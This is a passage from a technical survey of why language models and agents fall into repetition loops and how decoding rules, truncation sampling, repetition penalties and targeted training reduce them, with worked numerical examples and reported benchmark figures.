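Raising the temperature removes most loops in both versions of the puzzle and in the real reasoning models, because the model eventually samples another option, but it does not correct the underlying probabilities. In the example with five indistinguishable steps, a student that samples at a temperature of 1 picks the correct step 14% of the time. If every other choice leads back to the same decision, the student needs about seven attempts on average, while the teacher needs 1.4.

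When the puzzle models had to learn a difficult choice of branch from training paths that included some wrong turns, their paths at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. When the errors were small but persistent, the models averaged 29.6 steps and the perfect learner 29.9. Among real models, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped at high temperature but still wrote much longer answers than QwQ. Raising the temperature is thus an adequate remedy for small errors, but when errors are large it leaves the output much longer than necessary.

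Changing the training paths worked better where the problem was persistence. Pipis and colleagues lowered each branch's probability by 0.1 in the training data once a path had visited it. The model then never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and solved every test. They suggest that developers could similarly edit a teacher's answers, or add hints where students have difficulty, but they have not tried either on real reasoning models.

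### How far the explanations agree

The training objective and the data are hard to separate as causes of repetition. Maximum likelihood training teaches a model to reproduce the patterns in its text, so if copying earlier words helps predict that text, the model learns to copy. Welleck and colleagues interrupt this process by changing what the model optimises, and Li and colleagues do so by changing what it can learn from.

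Repetition in the training data does not fully explain looping, because learning errors also contribute. The OpenThinker3 students loop far more than the teacher they learned from, which rarely loops. Data still matters in this account, because a loop forms only if the easy step leads back to an earlier point. Qwen and Phi-4 chat models barely loop on the contest problems, while reasoning models from the same families loop heavily. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning text, which is full of restating and backtracking, and cite Li and colleagues in support.

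The puzzle also suggests where self-reinforcement could come from when human text contains so few loops. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in every 1,000 training paths with a path that only moved back and forth between the start and the junction. The model behaved as before early in a path, but once it had gone back several times, the probability of going back again climbed towards 1, because only the rare looping paths in training had looked like that. In the puzzle version with no wrong turns in training, this change raised the average number of returns to the start from 6 to 34 at a temperature of 0.2. A web page that repeats one line hundreds of times might have the same effect on a language model.

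Better learning alone is unlikely to eliminate repetition. Li and colleagues measured repetition in OPT, a family of open models with no post-training. Repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily. Even a perfect model can loop under greedy decoding, as in the biased coin example.

### What post-training has changed

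Post-training can raise or lower loop rates, depending on how repetitive the training examples are. Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and the share of repeated two-word sequences in its greedy output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. When they used instruction data built from Wikipedia text, which is about twice as repetitive, the share rose to 54.1%.

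Training on reasoning text often raises loop rates, and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, does not necessarily lower them. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its answers at temperature 0, and a version with some added reinforcement learning looped in 45%. Liquid AI's announcement of its small reasoning model, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, also reports that training on sample reasoning texts did not fix looping.

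Training aimed directly at loops has worked much better. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes one such method. The company has the model answer hard mathematics and coding prompts at low temperature, finds the loops and locates the first token of the first repeat. It then trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position while leaving other probabilities nearly unchanged. In one model, the repeats most often began with "the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" or "But", although several of these words normally introduce a new line of thought.

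| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of LFM2.5-2.6B | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, greedy decoding | 22.9% | 1.0% |

Test scores also rose, although the method teaches no mathematics or programming, so in many cases the model could already reach the answer but a loop kept it from doing so. Once the loops were gone, both models did best near greedy decoding and worse at a temperature of 1, so much of the usual advantage of high temperature for these models may have come from avoiding loops. Training for too long created new loops, and a second round of training was sometimes necessary because removing one trigger exposed others. The figures come from the company that developed the method and cover two small models.

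### Loops of actions in software agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search or a command line, and reading the results. Agents can loop without repeating any text within an answer. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop whenever an agent repeats a tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result. In one run, an agent exploring a grid of computers searched for a computer it hadn't visited, failed to mark it as visited, and ran the same search twice more.

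Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so agents often summarise their earlier steps. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history. When it summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, it looped in 57.3%. Runs with loops failed more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, though hard tasks probably cause both.

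An earlier copy of a phrase makes the phrase more probable, but in these loops a record of an earlier action usually makes the agent less likely to repeat it. Chen and colleagues compared 300 histories with copies that lacked the last completed action. Qwen3-8B repeated that action in 48.8% of samples without the record and in 3.3% with it. Forgetting cannot be the whole cause, however, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

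In *TIDE* (2026), an evaluation of agents in five environments, larger models looped less than smaller ones from the same family, and the largest hardly looped at all. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that agents' choices of action became steadily more predictable for tens or hundreds of turns before a loop began. In their tests, summarising the history reduced loops, from 13.7% to 9.6% for a Qwen coding model. Their result may differ from CodeGym's because they summarised the history when an agent seemed likely to loop, while the CodeGym agents summarised whenever their history grew too long.

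Chen and colleagues' remedy resembles Liquid AI's. They pair each repeated action with the first different, non-looping action the agent took later in the same run, and train the model to prefer the later one. With summaries still in use, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and its average run shortened from 15 steps to fewer than 5. Its success rate hardly changed, at 25.9% compared with 25.1%, so most of the repeated work had been wasted. The larger Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

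## Nucleus sampling and other ways of cutting off improbable words

Anyone who controls a language model's decoding rule can replace greedy decoding with random draws without retraining the model. Pure sampling rarely loops, but it occasionally picks a word that makes no sense. Truncation sampling is meant to avoid both problems by removing improbable tokens and drawing at random from the rest.

### Why rare mistakes add up

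Under pure sampling, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens have a small chance at every step. Suppose there are 40,000 of them, each with a probability of one in four million. Their combined probability, ε, is 1%, and the chance of drawing at least one of them in a text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Combined probability of unsuitable tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
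| 1% | 63% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

This calculation uses the same figure for every step, although the real figure varies with the context. It also leaves out the damage a bad token does to every later prediction by becoming part of the context. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's text deteriorates in this way.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives an extreme example of how one improbable word can spoil the text that follows. The paper uses a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text, and adds a small chance of drawing any word. The model wrote sensibly about a medical disorder until it drew a word that had never followed the previous four. It then had no useful counts for the new contexts and produced strings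 such as "uncle cowork". Neural networks handle unfamiliar contexts much better, so a single odd word does less harm.

### Four truncation rules

Every truncation rule chooses a set A of allowed tokens at each step, gives all other tokens a probability of zero and rescales what is left:

P′(x) = P(x) / Z if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, so the new probabilities again add up to 1. The rules differ only in how they choose A.

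Top-k sampling samples only from the k most probable tokens. In the ship example, "harbour" has a probability of 0.50, "bay" 0.25, "storm" 0.15 and "night" 0.10. With k = 2, only "harbour" and "bay" remain, and dividing by their total, 0.75, raises their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33.

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, allows the smallest set of most probable tokens V⁽ᵖ⁾ for which

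Σ P(x) ≥ p, summed over x in V⁽ᵖ⁾

With p = 0.8, the rule adds up probabilities, starting with the most probable word, until the total reaches at least 0.8. "Harbour" and "bay" total 0.75, and "storm" raises the total to 0.90, so the rule keeps these three words and drops "night".

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The top token here has a probability of 0.50, so a fraction of 0.1 sets the cut-off at 0.05 and keeps all four candidates. A fraction of 0.4 raises the cut-off to 0.20 and keeps only "harbour" and "bay".

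Locally typical sampling, also known as typical decoding, avoids words that are too predictable as well as words that are too surprising. It compares each token's surprise, −log P(x), with the entropy H, the average surprise. It then adds tokens in order of

|H + log P(x)|

starting with the smallest, until their total probability reaches p. In the ship example H is 1.21, and the four surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 1.90 and 2.30. "Bay" is closest to the average, followed by "harbour", "storm" and "night". With p = 0.8, the rule allows the same three candidates as nucleus sampling. With p = 0.2, a setting that Hewitt and colleagues included in their tests, it stops after "bay" and excludes the model's favourite word.

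| Rule | harbour | bay | storm | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Locally typical, p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Locally typical, p = 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Why a fixed number of candidates fails

The number of sensible next words changes from step to step. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, and only a few other words, such as "was", make sense. After "The" at the start of a text, thousands of words make sense.

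A fixed k cannot suit both peaked and flat distributions. With k = 40, top-k sampling allows 39 words besides "is", many of which don't fit, and rescaling makes each of them slightly more probable. In a flat distribution, the same k removes too many good words. If 1,000 words were equally good, each with a probability of 0.001, top-k sampling would discard 960 of them and make the remaining 40 words 25 times as probable. Over a long text, this makes the vocabulary bland.

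Nucleus sampling and min-p both adapt the number of allowed words to the context. According to Hewitt and colleagues, nucleus sampling with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand words after "The". After "My name", a p of 0.95 allows only "is". If 1,000 words were equally likely, min-p would allow them all. After "My name", a min-p fraction of 0.1 sets the cut-off at 0.096, a tenth of the probability of "is", so no other word is allowed.

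### How nucleus sampling did in tests

Holtzman and colleagues compared these settings using 5,000 passages from GPT-2 Large for each. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Method | Loops | Self-BLEU | Perplexity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 0.31 | 12.38 | – |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 0.28 | 22.73 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 0.35 | 10.25 | 0.79 |
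| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 13.82 | 0.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 3.48 | 0.08 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 13.13 | 0.97 |

Self-BLEU measures how much a method's passages resemble each other. Holtzman and colleagues scored 1,000 passages from each method on their overlap with the method's other 4,999, so a lower score means more variety. Nucleus sampling came close to human text in Self-BLEU, perplexity and how often it looped.

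HUSE combines human judgement with the model's probabilities. For each method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages seemed. A classifier then labelled passages as human or generated, using only that rating and the probability the model gave the text. The score approaches 1 when the classifier does little better than guessing. A method scores badly if its text reads oddly or is far more predictable than human writing.

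Top-k and nucleus sampling at first scored nearly 0 on HUSE, although people liked their output. Truncation rules give most tokens a probability of zero, and human writers often use those tokens, so the classifier could easily tell human text from generated text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore generated the passages for this test from a mixture, with a weight of 0.9 on the truncated distribution and 0.1 on the full one. The score of 0.97 is for this softened version of nucleus sampling, which can still pick improbable words, unlike the version people normally use.

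The choice of k mattered more than the choice between top-k and nucleus sampling. Top-k scored 0.19 with 40 candidates and 0.94 with 640, while nucleus sampling scored 0.97. Top-k with 640 candidates also matched the human loop rate. Holtzman and colleagues object that large values of k make the probability of the text vary a lot, which they take as a sign of incoherence, and that people rarely used values above 100. Their results support nucleus sampling over the top-k settings that were common at the time, but show only a small advantage over a well-chosen k.

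Continuations of a sentence about whales stranded in Western Australia show the typical failures. Top-k sampling with 640 candidates immediately changed the subject to the closure of a pumping station. With 40 candidates and a temperature of 0.7, the model wrote repeatedly about fishermen finding the whale off the coast of Bundaberg. Nucleus sampling stayed closest to the subject, although the text seemed to mix up whales and birds.

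### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

These results do not explain why deleting improbable words should help, when training has already fitted the probabilities to real text. Hewitt and colleagues trace the problem to how training treats surprises. If a word appears in the training text where the model gave it almost no probability, the loss becomes enormous. The safest policy is to put a little probability on every word, which statisticians call smoothing. Hewitt and colleagues write the model's distribution as a mixture:

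P(x) = λP\*(x) + (1 − λ)Q(x)

One account treats a language model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a small share of a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. This smoothing helps in predicting text but harms generated text, because some words are drawn from the nearly uniform part. On this account, truncation tries to undo the smoothing by finding the words that have some probability under the true distribution.

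The mixture also implies that a rule should never delete a word whose probability is far higher than smoothing alone could give it. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and λ is 0.8, smoothing adds only about four in a million to each word's probability, so a word with a probability of 4% must be a genuine candidate. Yet nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 deletes such a word if the more probable words already add up to 0.95. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so this rule deletes every other next word.

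A simple fixed threshold avoids this mistake. Epsilon sampling, one of the two rules Hewitt and colleagues propose, allows every word with a probability above ε, for example 0.0009. But it deletes too much after "The", where thousands of good words are individually improbable. Their other rule, eta sampling, lowers the threshold when the distribution is spread out:

η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−H))

With ε = 0.0009, the threshold stays at 0.0009 when one word has nearly all the probability. It falls to 0.000003 when 10,000 words are equally likely, because exp(−H) is then 0.0001.

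In tests on GPT-2 Large, the truncation rules had similar MAUVE scores, which measure how closely generated text resembles human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.932, locally typical sampling 0.922, epsilon sampling 0.936 and eta sampling 0.935, compared with 0.845 for pure sampling. Human readers saw a larger difference when they judged whether the end of a long text fitted its opening, preferring eta sampling in 53% of comparisons and nucleus sampling in 40%.

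Deleting fewer words can make the output worse. When a prompt listed countries and their capitals, nucleus sampling allowed only the correct next capital, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that nucleus sampling may be better for question answering.

The weakest part of the theory, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that models estimate spread-out distributions more accurately than concentrated ones. The near-uniform Q is also a strong simplification, because a model may assign one wrong word a probability far above a few millionths. No threshold can remove that word without also removing better words with lower probability.

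### A guarantee and its limits

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) defend truncation without assuming that the model's errors are uniform. They assume only that the model never underestimates any token's true log-probability by more than some amount δ, so the model gives every token at least exp(−δ) times its true probability.

An impossible token has a true probability of zero, so the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1. The model then gives those tokens at least exp(−δ) in total, which leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for the impossible token. A rule that allows only tokens to which the model gives more than 1 − exp(−δ) can never draw an impossible one.

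The guarantee is weak at the thresholds people use. If the model can underestimate a token's true probability by up to 10%, it can give an impossible token a probability of up to 0.10, so the threshold must be at least that high. A threshold of 0.0009 is guaranteed to be safe only if the model never underestimates any token by more than about 0.09%, which is far more accurate than anyone should expect. The theorem therefore does not explain why such low thresholds work well in practice.

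Finlayson and colleagues also examine one source of error, the softmax bottleneck. GPT-2 calculates about 50,000 logits from an internal state of roughly 1,000 numbers, so it cannot set each logit independently. Raising one token's logit also changes the logits of others, so some tokens get too much or too little probability.

Because the matrix that produces the logits is known, a program can work out which tokens might have a probability above zero only because of this restriction. In a made-up example with three tokens, the model outputs 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and the true probabilities can be at most 1.9 times as large. A plain threshold could guarantee only that the second token has a true probability above zero. With the matrix, the program can also prove this for the third token, but not for the first. It therefore accepts the third token and rejects the first, even though the model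 gives the first a higher probability, which no threshold could do.

Finlayson and colleagues' method, basis-aware threshold sampling, draws a token, runs this test and draws again if the token fails. No method was consistently best across the four sizes of GPT-2 at the usual settings. At settings close to greedy decoding, the version based on eta sampling scored higher than ordinary eta sampling at every size, by two to three points on a 100-point MAUVE scale. Human judges preferred the basis-aware version in 48% of comparisons and ordinary eta sampling in 47%; at a less restrictive setting, the figures were 43% and 38%. Even a simplified form of the test added about a tenth of a second per token.

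Both theories depend on a "true" distribution, and Finlayson and colleagues admit that its meaning is unclear for natural language. They use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in, so a token is possible if someone might write it there, which includes misspellings and spam. Avoiding impossible tokens is thus a much lower standard than writing well. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that deleting rare words can stop a model from discussing rare names and topics.

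### Why low settings bring loops back

Neither theory addresses repetition. Greedy decoding is very unlikely to pick an impossible token, yet it loops more than any other rule. Truncated sampling loops less than greedy decoding and beam search because it keeps some randomness. But it is less random than pure sampling, and in Holtzman and colleagues' tests no truncated setting looped less than pure sampling.

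Random sampling ends loops by occasionally choosing a token that breaks the repetition. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase, and at each step the next token of the phrase has a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative has 0.1. Pure sampling has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of repeating the whole phrase once more, but only a 1.5% chance of repeating it four more times in a row. A temperature of 0.5 raises the ratio between the two probabilities from 9 to 81, which gives each token of the phrase a probability of 0.988. The chance of one more copy rises to 88%, and the chance of four rises to 61%. These figures assume constant probabilities, but self-reinforcement would make the repeated tokens more likely with each copy.

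Lowering p or k makes loops more likely, as lowering the temperature does, but truncation can also remove every word that would end a loop, so the model cannot leave it. Holtzman and colleagues found that temperatures below 0.9 greatly increased repetition, and that every sampling method looped more when its setting was too low. With top-k sampling at k = 40, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the loop rate from 0.78% to 8.86%.

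Hewitt and colleagues tested how well each rule helps a model escape repetition already in the prompt. They took the first 35 words of 101 widely read Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each excerpt five more times. One prompt about the rapper Jay-Z ended with "and media proprietor" six times. The model then wrote five continuations of up to 512 words for each prompt. They counted a continuation as repetitive if its average surprise was below 1, because exact matching would miss loops with small variations.

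| Rule | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 54% | 61% | 47% | 27% |
| Locally typical | 51% | 61% | 56% | 37% |
| Epsilon | 28% | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| Eta | 37% | 40% | 26% | 12% |

Each rule used the setting that had given it the best MAUVE score. These settings scored nearly the same on ordinary text, but their results in this test differed by a factor of two. Epsilon and eta sampling did better because they keep improbable alternatives available when one word dominates.

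Locally typical sampling can fail to break a loop, even though it aims to avoid words that are too predictable. It judges predictability relative to the entropy, which also falls during a loop. If the next word of the loop has a probability of 0.95 and 50 others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.39. The loop's next word has a surprise of 0.05, much closer to 0.39 than the others' 6.9, so the method selects it first and, with p = 0.92, allows nothing else.

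These experiments used GPT-2, but newer models can also repeat themselves heavily under normal settings, as Qwen3-8B did in Ding and colleagues' tests. Truncation can't add randomness that the model's distribution lacks.

### Who can still set these controls

People who run open models on their own hardware can use any decoding rule, but the models' developers usually recommend settings. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the recommended temperatures for reasoning models are usually between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. The recommended temperature is 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 1 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

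Companies that sell access to closed models have taken most of these controls away. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, let developers set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, dropped temperature, top-p and top-k, and Kim warned in *Claude Opus 4.7* that code setting any of them would fail. For its newest models, Anthropic tells developers in the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to leave out all three settings because some values return an error. Developers can instead choose among five effort levels, which control how deeply the model thinks.

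A service can also ignore these settings without returning an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, does this with temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A developer who tests several temperatures this way would be comparing identical configurations.

OpenAI restricts the same controls on its reasoning models. When GPT-5 appeared, developers reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that it rejected any temperature other than the default of 1. Some wanted low temperatures for consistent answers in healthcare, and others relied on the setting for storytelling. According to OpenAI's documentation, as a developer quotes it on GitHub, GPT-5.4 accepts temperature and top-p settings only when reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI also rejects requests that set a temperature for GPT-6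 Astra, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to different companies' models. Developers can instead adjust the amount of reasoning, even in the middle of a conversation.

| Model | What a developer can set |
|---|---|
| Open models on one's own hardware | Any decoding rule |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, but not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 | None of temperature, top-p and top-k |
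| GPT-5.4 | Temperature and top-p, only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra | No temperature setting |

Closed models still need a decoding rule, but the company now chooses it. Users who run into a loop can change the prompt or the effort level, or switch models.

Some reasoning models also reject repetition penalties, although the evidence comes mainly from users. In the forum discussion of GPT-5, developers reported that the reasoning versions rejected OpenAI's frequency and presence penalties, while the non-reasoning chat version accepted both. A later forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that some newer reasoning models accept the two penalties when reasoning effort is "none", although OpenAI has not documented this.

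## Penalties on words already used, and whether they bring new topics

Temperature and truncation rules use only the probabilities at the current step. If a model has already written "harbour" six times and still gives it a probability of 0.50, nucleus sampling treats it like any other word with that probability. Before each draw, repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that already appear in the text.

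### Subtracting from the logit

The frequency penalty and the presence penalty both subtract from the logit of a used token. OpenAI documents the rule as

u′ⱼ = uⱼ − cⱼ × F − [cⱼ > 0] × P

Here uⱼ is the logit of token j and cⱼ is its count so far. The bracket equals 1 if the token has already occurred and 0 otherwise. The rule subtracts the frequency penalty F once for every earlier use, and the presence penalty P just once if the token has occurred at all.

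Suppose the text so far is "The ship left the harbour and sailed into the", and the four candidates have their usual logits of 1.61, 0.92, 0.41 and 0. Only "harbour" has already appeared. A presence penalty of 1 lowers its logit to 0.61 and its exponential from 5 to 1.84, so the sum of the four exponentials falls from 10 to 6.84. The probability of "harbour" drops from 0.50 to 0.27, while "bay" rises to 0.37, "storm" to 0.22 and "night" to 0.15. Greedy decoding would now choose "bay".

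The same penalty has little effect on a token that the model is nearly sure of. When the rule penalises one token with probability p and leaves the others alone, the new probability is

p′ = p·exp(−P) / (1 − p + p·exp(−P))

With P = 1, a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.97.

The two penalties have different effects once a word has occurred several times. For example, a longer text might have used "harbour" three times and "bay" once.

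| Candidate | Count so far | No penalty | Presence penalty of 1 | Frequency penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| bay | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| storm | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| night | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

If all four words had already occurred, a presence penalty would subtract 1 from every logit and leave the probabilities unchanged. Nearly all ordinary words have occurred by late in a long text, so the penalty stops affecting the choice between them. It still favours unused words, and most of those are unusual by then.

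Despite the name "frequency penalty", both rules depend on how many times a word has already appeared in the text and ignore its corpus frequency. At the start of a text, "the" has no penalty, even though it is the most common word in English. After one use each, "the" and "Benzedrine" receive the same penalty.

OpenAI suggests penalty values of about 0.1 to 1 to reduce repetition somewhat. Developers can go up to 2 to suppress it strongly, but OpenAI warns that this can noticeably degrade the text. Negative values make repetition more likely.

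### Words a text has to repeat

Common words still get the largest frequency penalties because they recur most often. If "the" makes up one word in twenty, a 400-word text contains it 20 times. A frequency penalty of 0.5 then subtracts 10 from its logit, which divides its odds by about 22,000. At that point, the model can write "the" only where its unpenalized logit is more than 10 above that of every unused alternative.

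Much of the repetition in good writing is necessary, such as full stops, line breaks and the name of the person the text is about. Penalties that count single tokens treat these like the words of a loop. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong repetition penalty can leave a model unable to use spaces or full stops.

They also found that a frequency penalty is poorly suited to reasoning models, whose answers can be very long. The penalty isn't adjusted for length, so the deductions grow until they effectively ban common tokens. QwQ-32B answered one mathematics problem with greedy decoding and a frequency penalty of only 0.3. It eventually began repeating one token until the penalty on it grew too large, then switched to another and repeated that.

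Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *From Hours to Minutes*, generated texts of up to 100,000 tokens. They observed that at such lengths the tokens already used may include nearly all common words, so they penalised only tokens within a fixed window of the most recent text.

Penalties also differ in which tokens they count. OpenAI's formula counts only tokens that the model has sampled, while the multiplicative penalty common in open-source software also counts those in the prompt, according to Modular's documentation page *inference parameters*. If someone pastes in an article and asks for a summary, the multiplicative penalty would already apply to the article's names when the model writes its first word.

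### Dividing the logit

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the multiplicative repetition penalty in *CTRL*, the paper on their 1.63-billion-parameter model of the same name. They wanted to keep the accuracy of greedy decoding without its loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Sydney and Melbourne, so random sampling sometimes picks a wrong answer. They therefore decoded almost greedily and divided the logit of every token already used by a number θ. They found that a θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between truthfulness and lack of repetition, but noted that the method works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

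Division fails for negative logits. Dividing −2 by 1.2 gives −1.67, which makes the used token more probable. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, traces the usual correction to a bug report that the software company Hugging Face received in 2019:

u′ = u / θ if u ≥ 0, and u × θ if u < 0

This always lowers the logit, but by an amount that depends on how far the logit is from zero. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so training does not fix where zero falls. Here is how a penalty on "harbour" changes its probability in the ship example when every logit shifts by the same amount.

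| Constant added to every logit | No penalty | Multiplicative penalty, θ = 1.3 | Presence penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| +5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| +20 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Logit sizes differ between models. Hollows found that the median logit of the top candidate was 13.3 in GPT-2 Large and 24.8 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At θ = 1.3, the rule would subtract about 3 from a used token with the first logit and nearly 6 from one with the second. A setting that works on one model can therefore be far too strong on another.

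To isolate the effect, Hollows ran each of five models twice, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. Each run continued 200 Wikipedia openings by 200 tokens with greedy decoding. Without a penalty, or with a presence penalty of 1, the two runs were identical. With a multiplicative penalty of 1.3, they differed at 58% to 96% of positions. Those figures mostly reflect how early the texts diverged, because two texts rarely match again once they diverge. In four of the models, the first difference typically came within ten tokens.

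### Broken brackets and quotation marks

A penalty may do no harm by changing a word in prose, but if it removes a bracket from a data file, the file becomes unreadable. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON, a format for structured data, to fit 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1, the default in the popular program Ollama, and only 23% at θ = 1.3. Most of the outputs that were still valid at θ = 1.3 came from specifications with no required fields, which need few brackets, commas or quotation marks.

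The cause is simple arithmetic. Suppose the correct token is a closing bracket with a positive logit u, which leads an unused runner-up by g. The penalty reverses their order when

g < u × (1 − 1/θ)

When u is 24.8, a token needs a lead of 2.3 to stay ahead after a penalty of 1.1, and a lead of 5.7 after a penalty of 1.3. On a second code model, this formula predicted almost perfectly which tokens the penalty would change.

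Limiting the penalty to a window of recent tokens made the results worse. In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, 29% of outputs were valid at θ = 1.3, but only 12% were valid with the program's default window of 64 tokens. Hollows attributes this to the penalty being concentrated on the most recent tokens, many of which the format requires. A window may therefore suit long prose but be a bad choice for structured data.

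Hollows also tested a version that applies θ to the logarithm of each token's probability. These logarithms are never positive, so the rule always multiplies, which is the same as raising the probability to the power θ. Adding a constant to every logit no longer changes the result, and at θ = 1.3 the share of valid JSON returned to 97%. But much of that improvement comes from a weaker penalty. At θ = 1.3, a token with a probability of 0.99 stays at almost exactly 0.99. On six of seven models, no setting up to 10 suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary rule did at 1.3. Hugging Face's software already uses this version for beam search and the ordinary one for greedy decoding and sampling, so the same parameter name refers to two different rules.

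Hollows classifies additive penalties as immune to both problems. A shift in the logits does not affect them, but the JSON tests covered only the multiplicative rule and its variant. A frequency penalty subtracts more from a comma's logit each time the model writes a comma, so it should also break a long enough JSON file.

### Banning repeated sequences

Another approach prevents any sequence of n tokens from appearing twice in the text. At each step, the software takes the last n − 1 tokens, finds every earlier place where they occurred, and sets the probability of the token that followed them to zero.

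In the ship example with n = 2, the rule uses only the last token, "the". It occurred earlier in "left the harbour", so the rule excludes "harbour", and the probabilities of the other three candidates rise to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With n = 3, the rule uses the last two tokens, "into the". That pair has not occurred before, so the probabilities don't change.

The ban doesn't limit single words, so "the" can appear any number of times. But it has no strength setting, and it blocks a repeated sequence even when the model gives the next token a probability near 1. If a surname takes three tokens, a ban with n = 3 allows it only once in a text. The second time, the model can write the first two tokens but must then choose a different third one. The same problem affects repeated choruses, quotations, legal phrases and lines of code. Penalties such as DRY make repeated sequences less likely without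 forbidding them.

A model can also satisfy a ban by changing one word, without adding anything new. "They walked along the shore" and "they walked along the beach" share no five-word sequence.

### What penalties do to vocabulary

Penalties make a text's words more varied. In *Beware of Words*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 500 essay topics and questions, and GPT-4 a subset of them, at nine settings of each penalty between −2 and 2. Lexical diversity rose roughly linearly with the presence penalty for both models and every type of text, and the text remained valid throughout.

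The frequency penalty gave usable text at only two of the nine settings, 0 and 0.5. At 1.0 and above, and at −0.5 and below, many of the words were not valid. Martínez and colleagues print excerpts from answers at high temperature or a high frequency penalty, one of which includes "renember" and "nhaturalresourcesinfrom". They excluded these settings from their analysis because every misspelling counts as a new word, which gives such text a very high lexical diversity score.

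Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, generated 2,000 texts with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 at each of 37 settings. They measured lexical diversity as the average number of words before the share of distinct words falls below 0.72. They tested the multiplicative penalty on top of pure sampling.

| Source of the text | Lexical diversity | Perplexity |
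|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 95 | 14 |
| Temperature 0.7, no penalty | 39 | 4 |
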